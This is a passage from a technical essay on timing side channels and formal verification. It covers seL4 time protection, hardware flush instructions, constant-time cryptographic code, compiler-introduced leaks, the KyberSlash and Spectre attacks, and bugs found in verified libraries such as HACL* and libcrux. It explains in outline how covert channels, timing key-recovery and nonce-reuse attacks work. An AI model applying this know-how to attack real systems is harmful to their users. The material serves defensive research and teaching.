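The Arm results are weaker evidence than they look. The noise limit for the branch target buffer was 73.5 millibits, so a channel of several hundredths of a bit could have gone unnoticed. The reading was also higher with the defence than without it.

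The Arm board used the i.MX 6, the one chip for which seL4 has all its main proofs. Without time protection, a sender on that chip could pass two bits per signal through the L1 data cache.

Ge and colleagues also tested several other channels:

- The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the spy looked for traces of the kernel's code in the cache. On x86 this carried 395 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit key in under a second. Separate copies of the kernel reduced it to a level too small to measure reliably.
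- The time taken to flush the cache carried 1.4 bits per signal on Arm. Waiting until a fixed time reduced this to 0.21 bits, which was within the noise limit of 0.24.
- A timer set by one domain to interrupt the next carried 0.9 bits per time slice on x86, until the kernel blocked such interrupts.
- A spy on another core recovered the pattern of a secret key from GnuPG, an encryption program, as it decrypted a file. Long gaps between visits to one part of the cache meant a 1 and short gaps meant a 0. With the cache partitioned, the spy saw nothing.

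The sender cooperated with the spy in all but the GnuPG test, so the figures are close to a worst case. Ge and colleagues say accidental leaks through the same hardware are generally slower by orders of magnitude. The slower rate may not matter much for a short secret that stays in use for years.

The defence had a fairly small effect on performance. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds on both processors, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond time slice. Flushing every cache would have taken 271 microseconds on x86 and 414 on Arm. With half the cache and padded switches, a set of standard benchmark programs ran 3.4% slower on average on x86 and 1.1% slower on Arm. The worst slowdowns were 11.1% on x86 and 7.1% on Arm.

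### Channels the processors could not close

Ge and colleagues traced the open L2 channel on x86 to the prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need and loads it early. The prefetcher keeps a record of past accesses, which the kernel had no practical way to clear. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the channel from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit. The researchers suspected that the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which cannot be turned off.

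If each signal took two milliseconds, as in the system-call test, the original L2 channel would have carried about 25 bits a second. A cooperating sender could then have leaked a 256-bit key in about ten seconds.

The x86 processor also had no usable instruction for flushing only the L1 caches, so the kernel had to push out their contents by reading through a large block of memory and making a long series of jumps. Whether this clears everything depends on the caches' replacement policy, which Intel does not document.

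The tests excluded other channels because no mainstream processor offered a way to close them. Cores share the connection to memory, so a sender on one core can slow down a spy on another by using that connection heavily. Many processors also run two programs on one core at once, which Intel calls hyperthreading. The two programs share almost all of the core's resources, so Ge and colleagues require both to belong to the same domain. They believe their design prevents Spectre attacks between domains, but say only new hardware can prevent Meltdown and a related attack called Foreshadow.

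### A flush instruction for RISC-V

RISC-V is an open design that anyone can extend, so researchers could add the missing operations themselves. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues introduced an instruction, `fence.t`, that clears the vulnerable state inside a core, so the time a switch takes no longer depends on what ran before. They built it into CVA6, an open-source core, and used it with an experimental version of seL4.

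In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues report that `fence.t` closed all known timing channels on that core. It added 0.4% to the core's silicon and took no longer than flushing the L1 data cache.

CVA6 runs instructions in order. Faster processors start later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, so they have much more hidden state to clear. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapts the instruction to one such core, the OpenC910, and reports full protection against timing channels with a performance overhead of 1.0%.

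These results weaken the argument that closing such channels must involve a large overhead. They come from research versions of open-source cores, though, and `fence.t` is not yet part of the RISC-V standard. According to the Trustworthy Systems project page, *Time Protection*, a RISC-V task group is considering it.

### Attempts to prove time protection

A proof about timing seems to need an exact account of how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers do not publish. Heiser and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2019. Their model treats time as some fixed but unknown function of the hardware state a domain can use:

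$$t = T(\mu_{\text{own}})$$

If a secret in another domain cannot affect μ_own, it cannot affect t either, whatever the function T is. The prover therefore only has to show that the kernel partitions and flushes the hardware state correctly and pads each switch to a fixed time.

The argument assumes that the hardware provides enough mechanisms to partition and flush its state, that these mechanisms work correctly, and that they cover all the state that affects timing. The third assumption is the hardest to check from outside, because a single forgotten buffer makes it false.

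Buckley and colleagues turned this plan into a conditional theorem in Isabelle. If a kernel meets certain requirements and the hardware behaves as specified, no secret reaches any hardware state that another domain can observe while it runs. Under the hardware specification, for example, the time needed to flush a core may depend only on state inside that core, and the time to reach an address in a shared cache may depend only on addresses that compete for the same space.

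The order in which a program accesses memory also affects the cache, and neither the C code nor the processor's manual specifies that order. Buckley and colleagues therefore track the set of addresses the kernel might access and prove the result for every possible sequence of accesses to them. If the set is {1, 2}, the theorem covers reading address 1 and then writing address 2, the same accesses in reverse order, and every longer sequence. The main requirement for the kernel is to keep the set within the running domain's share of memory.

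This work exposed a weakness in the 2019 defence. Domains still had to share some kernel data, and Ge and colleagues had loaded all of it into the cache at every switch so that the cache would always be in the same state. Buckley and colleagues found that no series of ordinary reads and writes can guarantee this unless one knows the cache's rule for discarding data. They concluded that the kernel could avoid the problem by giving each domain its own copy of nearly all this data and always accessing the rest in the same order.

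The theorem was about an extended model, and connecting it to seL4's existing proofs has been slow. Work stopped when funding ran out and restarted in 2025. The main obstacle, according to Sison's September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), is that many of seL4's older proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing. Once the specification recorded every address touched, each read changed the record, and more than 685 proofs still needed repair after the team had fixed others.

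The team now uses a fixed set of permitted addresses for each domain and proves that the kernel's references never point outside it. In September 2026 the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, and the proof for the C code depends on it, so seL4's code has not yet been proved to enforce time protection. The planned theorem covers a single 64-bit RISC-V core and domains that do not communicate.

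The problem is harder when domains communicate. Suppose domain A may send data to domain B, but B must not send anything back. If they share memory, B's reads can push A's data out of the cache, and A can detect this by timing its own accesses. Sison reports one solution that works on seL4, in which each domain keeps its own buffer and the kernel copies the data across when it switches between them.

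The hardware has made more progress than the proof. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the x86 and Arm processors in the earlier tests had no way to flush many parts of the core, and that no platform had an instruction for waiting until a fixed time. Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on CVA6, now has both. It also has a cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush one part at a time.

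### Attacks since 2018

Researchers are still finding new attacks. In 2025 a group at ETH Zurich published Branch Privilege Injection, which lets an ordinary program influence the kernel's branch predictions on many Intel processors, despite a hardware protection meant to prevent this. The attack shows why the assumption that such protections work correctly needs its own evidence. On AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones, the same group's VMScape attack lets a virtual machine read secrets from the host program that manages it.

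*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, July 2026) states that new lines of attack continue to appear despite years of defences. It gives no count, so it does not show whether the rate has fallen.

Proof techniques can also find such flaws. *VeriCHERI* (2024) presents a method for checking processors that use CHERI, a hardware system for controlling memory access. The method found three security bugs in one small core, CHERIoT Ibex, including one that could have allowed a Meltdown-style attack. Verifying the core against its instruction-set specification would have missed that bug, because the core computed the correct results.

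### A processor proved against a timing contract

A processor's instruction set specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Lau and colleagues add a leakage contract, which lists the facts that may affect timing. Secret data may affect timing only through these facts. Their list includes the addresses a program accesses, which way its branches go, whether a number it multiplies is zero, and what it writes to two registers that control how the processor handles interrupts.

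They designed a small processor that executes speculatively and proved in Rocq that it obeys this contract. The proof compares the processor with an imaginary copy that has the same control logic but dummy values in place of secret data. When the real processor's control logic depends on secret data, the copy is given only the information the contract allows to leak, such as "this branch was taken". The proof shows that the two always take the same number of cycles. Since the copy never holds the secrets, the real processor's timing can reveal nothing about them beyond what the contract allows.

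The copy receives each fact about an instruction only after no earlier instruction can cancel that instruction. This rules out Spectre on this processor. If a wrong prediction led the processor to read a secret and the secret changed its timing, the copy could not match that timing and the proof would fail.

Lau and colleagues also proved a machine-code checker sound and used it on a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher. Together, the proofs show that running this code on this processor does not leak the key through cycle-level timing.

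The processor is far simpler than one in a phone or server. It supports a small set of RISC-V instructions and runs one program thread at a time. The proof does not cover power consumption, and it relies on an abstract model of the memory system and on 200 lines of unproved code that translate the design into a standard hardware language. Lau and colleagues have not yet tested the processor in a working computer.

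### Did the attacks refute verification?

All of seL4's theorems remained true after Spectre and Meltdown were discovered, but on a 2017 Intel processor the attacks let programs running on the verified kernel read each other's secrets. Someone who installed seL4 to keep those secrets apart might easily have taken the theorems to promise that protection, and reading every line of the proof would not have revealed the leak.

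seL4's developers reply that the attacks exposed a missing contract. An instruction set that leaves out timing gives a kernel nothing from which to prove that timing is safe. The later research supports them on the main point. It shows that people can specify such a contract, build hardware to meet it at low cost and, for a small processor, prove that the hardware obeys it.

For most computers, however, the reply describes a future possibility. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested did not meet their contract, and proving a kernel correct cannot add a missing flush instruction to the processor. Outsiders also cannot inspect a commercial processor's design, so even if its manufacturer agreed to a contract, they would have to rely on the manufacturer's word and on tests. seL4's proofs therefore help defenders much less with secrecy than with integrity whenever untrusted programs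 share a processor with secrets.

The two contracts also solve different problems. The processor in *Granite* protects programs that keep secrets out of their addresses and branches. Its contract allows addresses to affect timing, so a malicious program that already has a secret could still send it to a spy program by choosing which addresses to access. Time protection is meant to stop this, but its proof assumes that the flush instruction works correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems, a company called PlanV will verify the hardware that implements `fence.t`, which would replace part of that assumption with a proof.

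## Timing leaks in verified cryptographic code

On most processors, an operating system cannot fully hide one program's activity from another. Cryptographers therefore try to write constant-time code, whose activity reveals no secrets. Despite the name, its running time may still depend on public facts such as the length of a message. *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules for such code: it must never branch on a secret, access memory at an address that depends on a secret, or do variable-time arithmetic on secret data.

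### Why functional correctness does not cover timing

Suppose a function has to return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious code is:

`if (bit) return x; else return y;`

The processor takes a different path for each value of the bit, so an attacker may be able to learn the bit from the running time or from traces in the branch predictor. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give a version without a branch. It first computes a mask, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and then combines the inputs:

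`return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);`

For example, code can use a bit to choose between the four-bit numbers x = 1010 and y = 0110 by computing (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask). If the bit is 1, the mask is 1111, so the left half gives 1010, the right half gives 0000, and the result is 1010. If the bit is 0, the mask is 0000, so the left half gives 0000, the right half gives 0110, and the result is 0110. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases.

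Both versions have the same specification, and both meet it for every input. A proof of functional correctness therefore cannot tell them apart.

To express the difference, researchers add to the model a record of what the program does. In the basic form that Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, describe, the record O lists the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. A program is constant-time if

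$$O(p, s_1) = O(p, s_2)$$

for every public input p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂. The version with `if` fails, because its record is "true" for one secret and "false" for the other. The masked version passes, because its record is empty for both.

The definition assumes that running time, which it does not model, depends only on what is in the record. An attacker who measures the running time would then learn no more than one who can read the whole record. This assumption has failed several times on real processors.

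Some tools use types to enforce rules against timing leaks. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan et al., 2025) describes how the verified library HACL\* does this. Each number in the source code has a type that marks it as secret or public. The type checker rejects any code that uses a secret number in a division or comparison, or as an array index. A secret becomes public only through an explicit `declassify` operation, and people have to review each use of it.

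Other tools compare two runs that differ only in the secret. A prover can do this for all pairs of secrets at once. A tester runs the program with a few different keys and looks for differences in the record, which can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out. But testing works easily on the final compiled machine code.

### Compilers that put the branch back

HACL\*'s guarantee covers its C code, which users usually compile with an ordinary compiler. To find leaks introduced by compilation, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with GCC 5 to 13 and LLVM 5 to 18, for six kinds of processor and at up to seven levels of optimization. They ran the cryptographic functions in an emulator with different keys and compared the branches taken and memory addresses accessed, filtering out leaks already in the source code.

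Of 5,716 binaries built from eight libraries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. The leaks were in five of the libraries: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, Libsodium and HACL\*.

HACL\*'s code for a widely used elliptic curve contains a masked selection much like the one above. LLVM recognizes the pattern and replaces it with an internal instruction that chooses between two values. A later compiler stage translates that instruction for each processor. LLVM 13 to 15 produced a branch for RISC-V and 32-bit x86 at every optimization level except the lowest. For MIPS and 32-bit Arm, LLVM 14 and 15 sometimes produced code that uses the secret to choose the address of x or y, then loads the value from that address.

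The leak comes from the tools, the fifth of the six places where a flaw can occur, even though the compiler meets the C standard's requirements. The output stays the same, so this is not a miscompilation, and the proof about the C code remains true.

Schneider and colleagues did not test whether the leaks were exploitable, so the percentages do not show how often an attacker could steal a key. They found fewer leaks on 64-bit x86 and Arm, the most common processors in computers and phones, but they ran each function only eight times and may have missed rare leaks. Switching off optimization reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them. LLVM began to simplify masks aggressively in version 12, and a future version may recognize patterns that are safe today.

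libcrux, a partly verified Rust library from the company Cryspen, has the same weakness. Bhargavan, one of its developers, acknowledges that a clever compiler may turn its constant-time code into branching code. Cryspen tries to prevent this through careful coding practices but proves nothing about side channels in the compiled program. He asks anyone for whom such attacks are a crucial threat to talk to Cryspen before using libcrux. The company plans to work with researchers on verifying the compiled code.

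A proof about the compiler can close this gap. In *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), Barthe, Blazy and colleagues modified CompCert and proved that the modified compiler turns constant-time source programs into constant-time compiled ones. According to Arranz Olmos and colleagues, this required only mild changes.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoids the compiler for some routines by writing them in assembly language. In 2024, *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS*, by Chapman, Petcher and colleagues, described one of the company's verified assembly libraries only as "designed to offer" constant-time behaviour. By May 2026, *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, by Kostic and Chapman, listed constant-time behaviour among the properties that AWS proves for assembly code with the proof checker HOL Light. It reported 63 such proofs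 for two new cryptographic standards. For the C code around these routines, it listed only proofs of memory and type safety.

### KyberSlash: division that takes longer for some secrets

Kyber is a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has standardized it as ML-KEM. Kyber's official reference code had no branches or memory addresses that depended on secrets, but until December 2023 it divided secret numbers by 3329. When it decrypts a message, it turns each number t from 0 to 3328 into one bit b:

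$$b = \left\lfloor \frac{2t + 1664}{3329} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication, which takes the same time for all inputs on most processors. But GCC generally keeps the division when the programmer asks for small code, a common choice for small devices. Bernstein and colleagues found that dividing by 3329 on the Arm Cortex-A72 processor takes three cycles if the number being divided is below 3329 and at least five if it is larger. For t = 800, the number being divided is 3,264, so the division takes three cycles and the bit is 0. For t = 900, it is 3,464, so the division takes five cycles and the bit is 1.

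A timing difference of two cycles is enough to recover a secret key if the attacker can repeat the measurement. Bernstein and colleagues sent specially made ciphertexts to a Raspberry Pi 2 and timed its decryption from another program on the same device. They recovered the complete secret key in all ten attempts, each within two to four hours. An attack on a second weakness, KyberSlash2, in the code that compresses ciphertexts, recovered the key from a small Arm microcontroller within four minutes, again in all ten attempts.

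Goutam Tamvada, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Franziskus Kiefer found the KyberSlash timing leak while translating a Rust version of Kyber into F\* to prove it correct. They marked all inputs as secret, then relabelled the public ones by hand. The type checker immediately flagged a division on secret data. According to the KyberSlash project's timeline, Daniel J. Bernstein later found the same problem independently while analysing the reference code.

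The same type checker missed KyberSlash2 because the three researchers had marked ciphertexts as public. They had rewritten the division for secret messages but kept it for ciphertexts. The label was right for ciphertexts that arrive over the network but wrong for the one the recipient computes. To detect tampering, the recipient decrypts the incoming ciphertext, encrypts the result again and compares the two. The recomputed ciphertext must stay secret because it reveals how the attacker's manipulated message decrypted. Two other researchers announced KyberSlash2 on 30 December 2023. After Bhargavan and his colleagues corrected the label, the type checker flagged that division too.

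The labels are part of the specification, so the missed leak belongs to the third of the six places. The original weakness in the reference code was an ordinary flaw in unverified software.

Many libraries had copied the divisions. The KyberSlash project's list of patched software includes the official code, AWS-LC, Botan, Cloudflare's CIRCL, liboqs, PQClean and Zig's standard library. In June 2024 the project still listed four others as unpatched. BoringSSL and libjade, a library written in the verification-friendly language Jasmin, reportedly never had the problem. Bernstein and colleagues did not check which of the patched libraries had been exploitable.

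The compiler study would have missed KyberSlash because it recorded only branches and addresses. Bernstein and colleagues extended Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program uses uninitialized memory, to find such leaks by testing. They marked secrets as uninitialized so that Valgrind warned whenever a division used one. This caught every KyberSlash division, but only in programs compiled with settings that produced division instructions.

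Whether an instruction is safe to use on secrets depends on the processor. Even multiplication takes variable time on some embedded chips, so a type system that allows it on secrets doesn't prevent the resulting timing leaks. *Let's DOIT* addresses this problem on Intel processors by compiling cryptographic code according to Intel's timing guarantees.

### Constant-time code under speculation

Spectre attacks break the assumption behind constant-time code in another way, because the record lists only what a program does in a normal run.

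Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2019), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, extended the definition. Their record also covers what the processor does speculatively, and the attacker chooses a list d of every prediction and the order in which instructions execute. A program is speculative constant-time if

$$O(p, s_1, d) = O(p, s_2, d)$$

for every p, s₁, s₂ and every possible d. Since the attacker has full control over the predictions, nobody needs to know how a real branch predictor works.

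"Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era" extends the definition of constant-time code to cover speculative execution and presents Pitchfork, a tool that looks for violations. It was tested on four pieces of cryptographic code that already met the older definition, each written in both C and FaCT, a language whose compiler generates constant-time code. Pitchfork found violations in three of the four C versions and two of the four FaCT versions. The FaCT violations appeared only when Pitchfork also modeled the processor reading old data from memory before an earlier write had finished.

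One leak in Libsodium was outside the encryption code. The compiler had added a check for stack damage, with an error handler that runs if the check fails. The check never fails in a normal run, but the processor may wrongly predict that it will and start running the handler. The handler goes through a linked list, and the processor may also wrongly predict that the list continues past its last item. It then uses secret data as the address of the next item and accesses memory there.

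When running the FaCT version of some OpenSSL code, the processor could speculatively return to an earlier line that used a register to compute an address. The register had previously held the public length of an array, but now held a value that depended on a secret.

Cauligi and colleagues found these violations in a model and did not turn them into attacks on real machines, but the violations show that FaCT's guarantee did not extend to speculation. A clean result from Pitchfork is weak evidence of safety, because the tool followed speculation for at most 250 instructions, and for only 20 when it included the reads of old data. OpenSSL's developers responded to the wider problem by changing their security policy, which now excludes side-channel attacks by programs running on the same physical machine.

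### Jasmin and the cost of protection

Jasmin gives programmers almost as much control over cryptographic code as assembly language does. Its compiler is proved in Rocq to preserve both a program's results and the ordinary constant-time property. In 2023, *Typing High Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1* introduced a type system for speculative constant-time in Jasmin.

The simplest defence is to put a speculation barrier after every branch, but this is slow. Jasmin uses a cheaper method called selective speculative load hardening:

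1. The program executes one barrier and sets a flag to 0.
2. After a branch, it checks the branch condition again with a conditional move, an instruction whose result the processor does not predict. If the processor has taken the wrong path, the flag becomes all ones.
3. Before using a vulnerable value as an address, the program combines the value with the flag, for example with a bitwise OR. On the correct path this changes nothing. On a wrong path the result is all ones, whatever the secret was.

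The type system has a third label, "transient", for values that are public in a normal run but may contain secrets after a wrong prediction. It rejects programs that use such values as addresses or branch conditions without protecting them first. *SNIP* (2024) compares the overhead of this method, about 1%, with about 20% for an earlier approach in Jasmin.

An ordinary compiler can remove these protections. Arranz Olmos and colleagues give an example in which a program checks that i is below 10, enters the branch and then checks again to update the flag. The second check is redundant in C, so GCC deletes it even at a low level of optimization. Compiling without optimization is also unsafe, because GCC then keeps more variables in memory, where a speculative write outside an array can overwrite them.

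The verified Jasmin compiler could also introduce a leak. To save space, it could store two arrays in the same part of memory at different times. After a wrong prediction by the processor, the program might read from the second array before filling it, and so read a secret left over from the first. Jasmin's theorems did not cover this because they applied only to runs without wrong predictions.

Arranz Olmos and colleagues then proved in Rocq that nine compiler steps, including one that reuses memory, preserve speculative constant-time. They had to change the type system to treat uninitialized variables as secret. All the code in libjade needed only small corrections, which did not slow it down. The proof covers a small compiler modelled on Jasmin's, not the full Jasmin compiler.

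*Protecting cryptographic code against Spectre-RSB (and, in fact, all known Spectre variants)*, by Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, deals with function returns. Processors predict where a function will return to, and an attacker can influence the prediction. The Jasmin compiler replaces each return with a series of comparisons and jumps to the places that call the function. A wrong prediction can then lead only to one of those places, where the flag can detect it. A processor setting prevents reads of old data.

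The table shows how much all these protections slow the code on an Intel processor. ChaCha20 is a cipher, Poly1305 detects changes to a message, and X25519 is an older method of agreeing on a key.

| Operation | Unprotected (cycles) | Protected (cycles) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20, 128 bytes | 344 | 398 | 15.7% |
| ChaCha20, 16 kilobytes | 19,040 | 19,068 | 0.15% |
| Poly1305, 128 bytes | 138 | 180 | 30.4% |
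| X25519 | 102,848 | 104,428 | 1.5% |
| Kyber512, decryption | 29,302 | 30,714 | 4.8% |
| Kyber768, decryption | 46,138 | 49,294 | 6.8% |

The large percentage slowdowns for short messages come mainly from the barrier at the start, which takes about the same time regardless of message length. The slowdown is small for most uses, so speed is no longer a strong argument against such protection.

However, the guarantee applies only to whole programs, because a call to an unprotected outside function can bypass the defences. The Kyber code in the test made such a call to obtain random numbers. The proof also leaves out declassification, which real cryptographic code needs in order to publish some results, such as ciphertexts, and it covers a small core language, not the full Jasmin compiler.

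Later work has extended the method but has not completed the chain. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) lays the foundations for carrying proofs of cryptographic security down to assembly code, but leaves a type system for speculative constant-time at that level to future work. *Towards Robust Secure Compilation in Presence of Speculative Execution* (2026) explores adding speculation to CompCert's model and inserting barriers after branches. In October 2026, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues presented *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, which adapts three existing tools for ordinary constant-time to the form of Spectre that exploits mispredicted branches.

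*dfence* (2026) proposes a barrier instruction that can protect a single register and adds it to Jasmin's compiler for RISC-V. The paper's type system guarantees speculative constant-time only for source code. According to the paper, as of August 2026, researchers are actively working on proving that a compiler like Jasmin's preserves this property.

### Prefetchers and clock speeds

GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, uses information that is missing even from a record of the program's speculative execution. It exploits a prefetcher in some Apple processors that examines the data in memory as well as the addresses a program has used. If a value in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored at that address. An attacker can choose inputs so that an intermediate result looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right, then check the cache to see whether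 the prefetcher loaded that address. The program itself never uses the value as an address, so its record is the same for every key. This kind of prefetcher violates an assumption in Cauligi and colleagues' definition, that the processor's predictors do not themselves leak secrets.

Hertzbleed, an attack published in 2022, exploits changes in processor clock speed. Bernstein and colleagues note that many processors adjust their speed according to how much power they use. Power use depends slightly on the data, so the same instructions can take longer for some secrets than for others. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit differences in power use by timing the code, without a power meter next to the device.

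Researchers studying constant-time code have repeatedly found a leak outside the model, extended the model to include it, and proved the programs and compilers correct again. Each extension helps defenders because the new proof covers all inputs and, for speculative execution, all predictions. But the work is slow. More than eight years after Spectre was disclosed, the proof for the full Jasmin compiler was still unfinished, and users of older verified code had no new theorem to rely on.

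The pattern may not work for every leak. Programmers can avoid dividing secrets, and a compiler can protect addresses after a wrong prediction. But if the record included every value that affects power use, almost any program that computed with a secret would fail the test. A useful proof against Hertzbleed would need either a hardware guarantee that clock speed does not depend on secrets, or a way of computing that masks the secrets with random numbers.

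## Bug reports from deployed cryptographic libraries: HACL*, libcrux and AWS

Besides timing leaks, users and auditors have reported code in verified cryptographic libraries that computes wrong results, accepts invalid signatures or crashes. HACL\* has a long record to examine because Firefox and Linux have used its code for years.

### HACL\*

Bhargavan, one of HACL\*'s creators, reports that its developers wrote and proved 245,000 lines of F\*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The tool that produces the C also adds 1,800 lines of unproved code, called stubs, for small platform-specific tasks.

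In nine years of use (2017 to 2026), the developers twice found a mistake in a specification and had to change the code and proofs to match the correction. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, on platforms that the developers' automatic tests did not include. Some of these bugs were in code that handles byte order. Processors differ in the order in which they store a number's bytes, so a stub that assumes the wrong order reads 258 (1×256 + 2) as 513 (2×256 + 1).

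The stubs make up slightly more than 1% of the generated code, yet Bhargavan reports more bugs there than in the specifications, and none in the proved code. This is a good record, but Bhargavan co-wrote the library and doesn't list the bugs or say how many were in the stubs. His account also omits the timing leaks that compilers have added to HACL\*'s C code.

Daily use supports part of the claim. If a cipher in Firefox gave wrong output on ordinary data, the browser and the web server could not communicate, and somebody would soon notice. But an error on one input in several billion could stay hidden for years. Bhargavan mentions a typical source of errors in unverified libraries, a missed carry from one part of a long number to the next. Some carries happen very rarely, so a proof is much better than daily use at ruling out such mistakes.

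### libcrux and the November 2025 fault

Cryspen, where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, built libcrux partly from HACL\* code translated into Rust and partly from newer algorithms written directly in Rust. Its developers use a tool called hax to translate the new code into F\*, where they prove properties of it. According to Bhargavan's slides for the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, one reason to prefer Rust is that 90% of the time in earlier projects went into proving that C and assembly code used memory safely. Rust's compiler enforces most memory safety by itself.

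Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal have adopted code from libcrux for encryption that should withstand quantum computers, according to the OpenSSL Conference's *High-Assurance Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025). In June 2026 Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate company, CE Labs, under Franziskus Kiefer (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). Cryspen kept the verification tools, with Bhargavan in charge, and has since renamed itself pereq. Some accounts of the bugs use the name CE Labs for events from when Cryspen still ran the library.

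In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, reported that libcrux, given the same seed, generated different public keys and signatures on a computer with an Ampere Altra processor than on an Apple computer.

The cause was libcrux's unverified fallback for one processor instruction. On many newer Arm processors, this instruction combines two 64-bit numbers, a and b, with exclusive or (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever their bits differ, and rotates the result. The hash function SHA-3 uses this operation repeatedly. For processors without the instruction, the fallback built the rotation from two shifts. According to the security company Miggo, one of them shifted b instead of a XOR b.

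Four-bit numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that a is 1101 and b is 1010, and the program has to rotate a XOR b to the right by one place:

- In the correct version, a XOR b is 0111. Shifting it right by one place gives 0011, shifting it left by three gives 1000, and combining the two gives 1011.
- In the faulty version, the right shift still gives 0011, but shifting b left by three places gives 0000. The result is 0011.

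Wrong SHA-3 output corrupted everything that depended on it. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists incorrect shared secrets from ML-KEM, the key-agreement standard based on Kyber, and invalid signatures from ML-DSA, the matching signature standard. Version 0.0.4 fixed the fault. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced the fault himself and that the modern Arm machines he tested on never ran the fallback.

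This flaw was in unverified code around the proved code, as with the HACL\* stubs. Comparing the fallback with the real instruction on a few random numbers would almost certainly have caught it.

### Nine vulnerabilities in unverified code

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Signal's code depends on hpke-rs, which implements HPKE, a standard way to encrypt messages to someone's public key. Nadim Kobeissi is a cryptographer at Symbolic Software, the firm that found the wrong rounding constant in a specification.

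Nine of the thirteen were in code without a proof. The most serious was probably in hpke-rs, which derived the nonce for each message from a counter of the messages sent so far. A nonce is a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that the counter had 32 bits, so in programs compiled for release it returned to zero after 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion. The code's overflow check compared the counter with 2⁹⁶−1, which no 32-bit number can reach.

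With a cipher such as ChaCha20, the nonce and the key determine a stream of random-looking bits k, and the sender XORs each message with it. If two messages m₁ and m₂ use the same nonce, an eavesdropper can XOR the two encrypted messages and cancel the stream:

$$(m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

When two messages share a nonce, anyone who can guess part of one can read the same part of the other. With AES-GCM, another common cipher, repeating a nonce also lets the attacker forge messages.

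The bug was a real danger to a busy server but harmless to most phones, because a program would have to send a very large number of messages in a single HPKE session to reach the limit. That would take 136 years at one message a second and 50 days at a thousand a second.

A mistake in the calling code can also cancel the benefit of a proved function. libcrux's verified decryption function correctly returns an error when somebody has tampered with a message. In an unverified wrapper in one part of the library, the correct line for handling that error was commented out, and the wrapper stopped the whole program instead. An attacker could therefore crash the program with a single malformed message.

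hpke-rs also lacked a check that the HPKE standard requires. With certain specially chosen public keys, the key-agreement method X25519 produces a shared secret of all zeros, whatever the other side's private key is. The standard therefore tells programs to stop if they see an all-zero secret. Without this check, an attacker who supplied such a key could predict the keys that protected the messages.

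Two faults affected ML-DSA signatures. A verifier must reject a signature if certain numbers in it are too large, but libcrux compared them with the wrong limit. RustSec (2026), the Rust community's vulnerability database, confirms that programs accepted signatures that a correct implementation would reject. The other fault was a missing bounds check on a different part of the signature. *Verification Theatre* also lists a byte-order bug that caused decryption failures in Signal. It is the only one of the nine bugs for which the paper's abstract reports harm to users.

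Some of the nine were much less serious. The code that generated keys for Ed25519, a signature method, set five bits of the seed to constant values when they should have been random. This reduced the number of possible seeds from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search, as Symbolic Software acknowledges. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists this bug and the crash, along with faulty checks on X25519 secret keys.

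Another finding, that libcrux accepted two versions of the same signature in the older ECDSA method, is open to dispute. Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature (r, s) into a second valid one, (r, n−s), where n is a fixed public number. Bitcoin requires signers to use the smaller of s and n−s, because a second valid signature can change a transaction's identifier. ECDSA itself has no such rule, so whether accepting both is a vulnerability depends on what the program does with signatures.

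Kobeissi sorts the findings into five types of failure, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes:

1. Platform-specific instructions behave differently from the model used in the proof.
2. Code that calls the verified functions leaves out required checks or mishandles errors.
3. The specification is consistent but omits something that real uses need, such as Bitcoin's rule about signatures.
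4. Code that joins verified parts together puts steps in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable.
5. The specification or the proof itself contains an error.

Types 2 and 4 are mistakes in unverified code, and programmers make the same mistakes in libraries that have no proofs. A reviewer who knows where the proofs end can at least concentrate on the unverified code. Type 5 occurs only in verified software and accounts for four of the thirteen vulnerabilities.

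### Two errors in the ML-KEM specification

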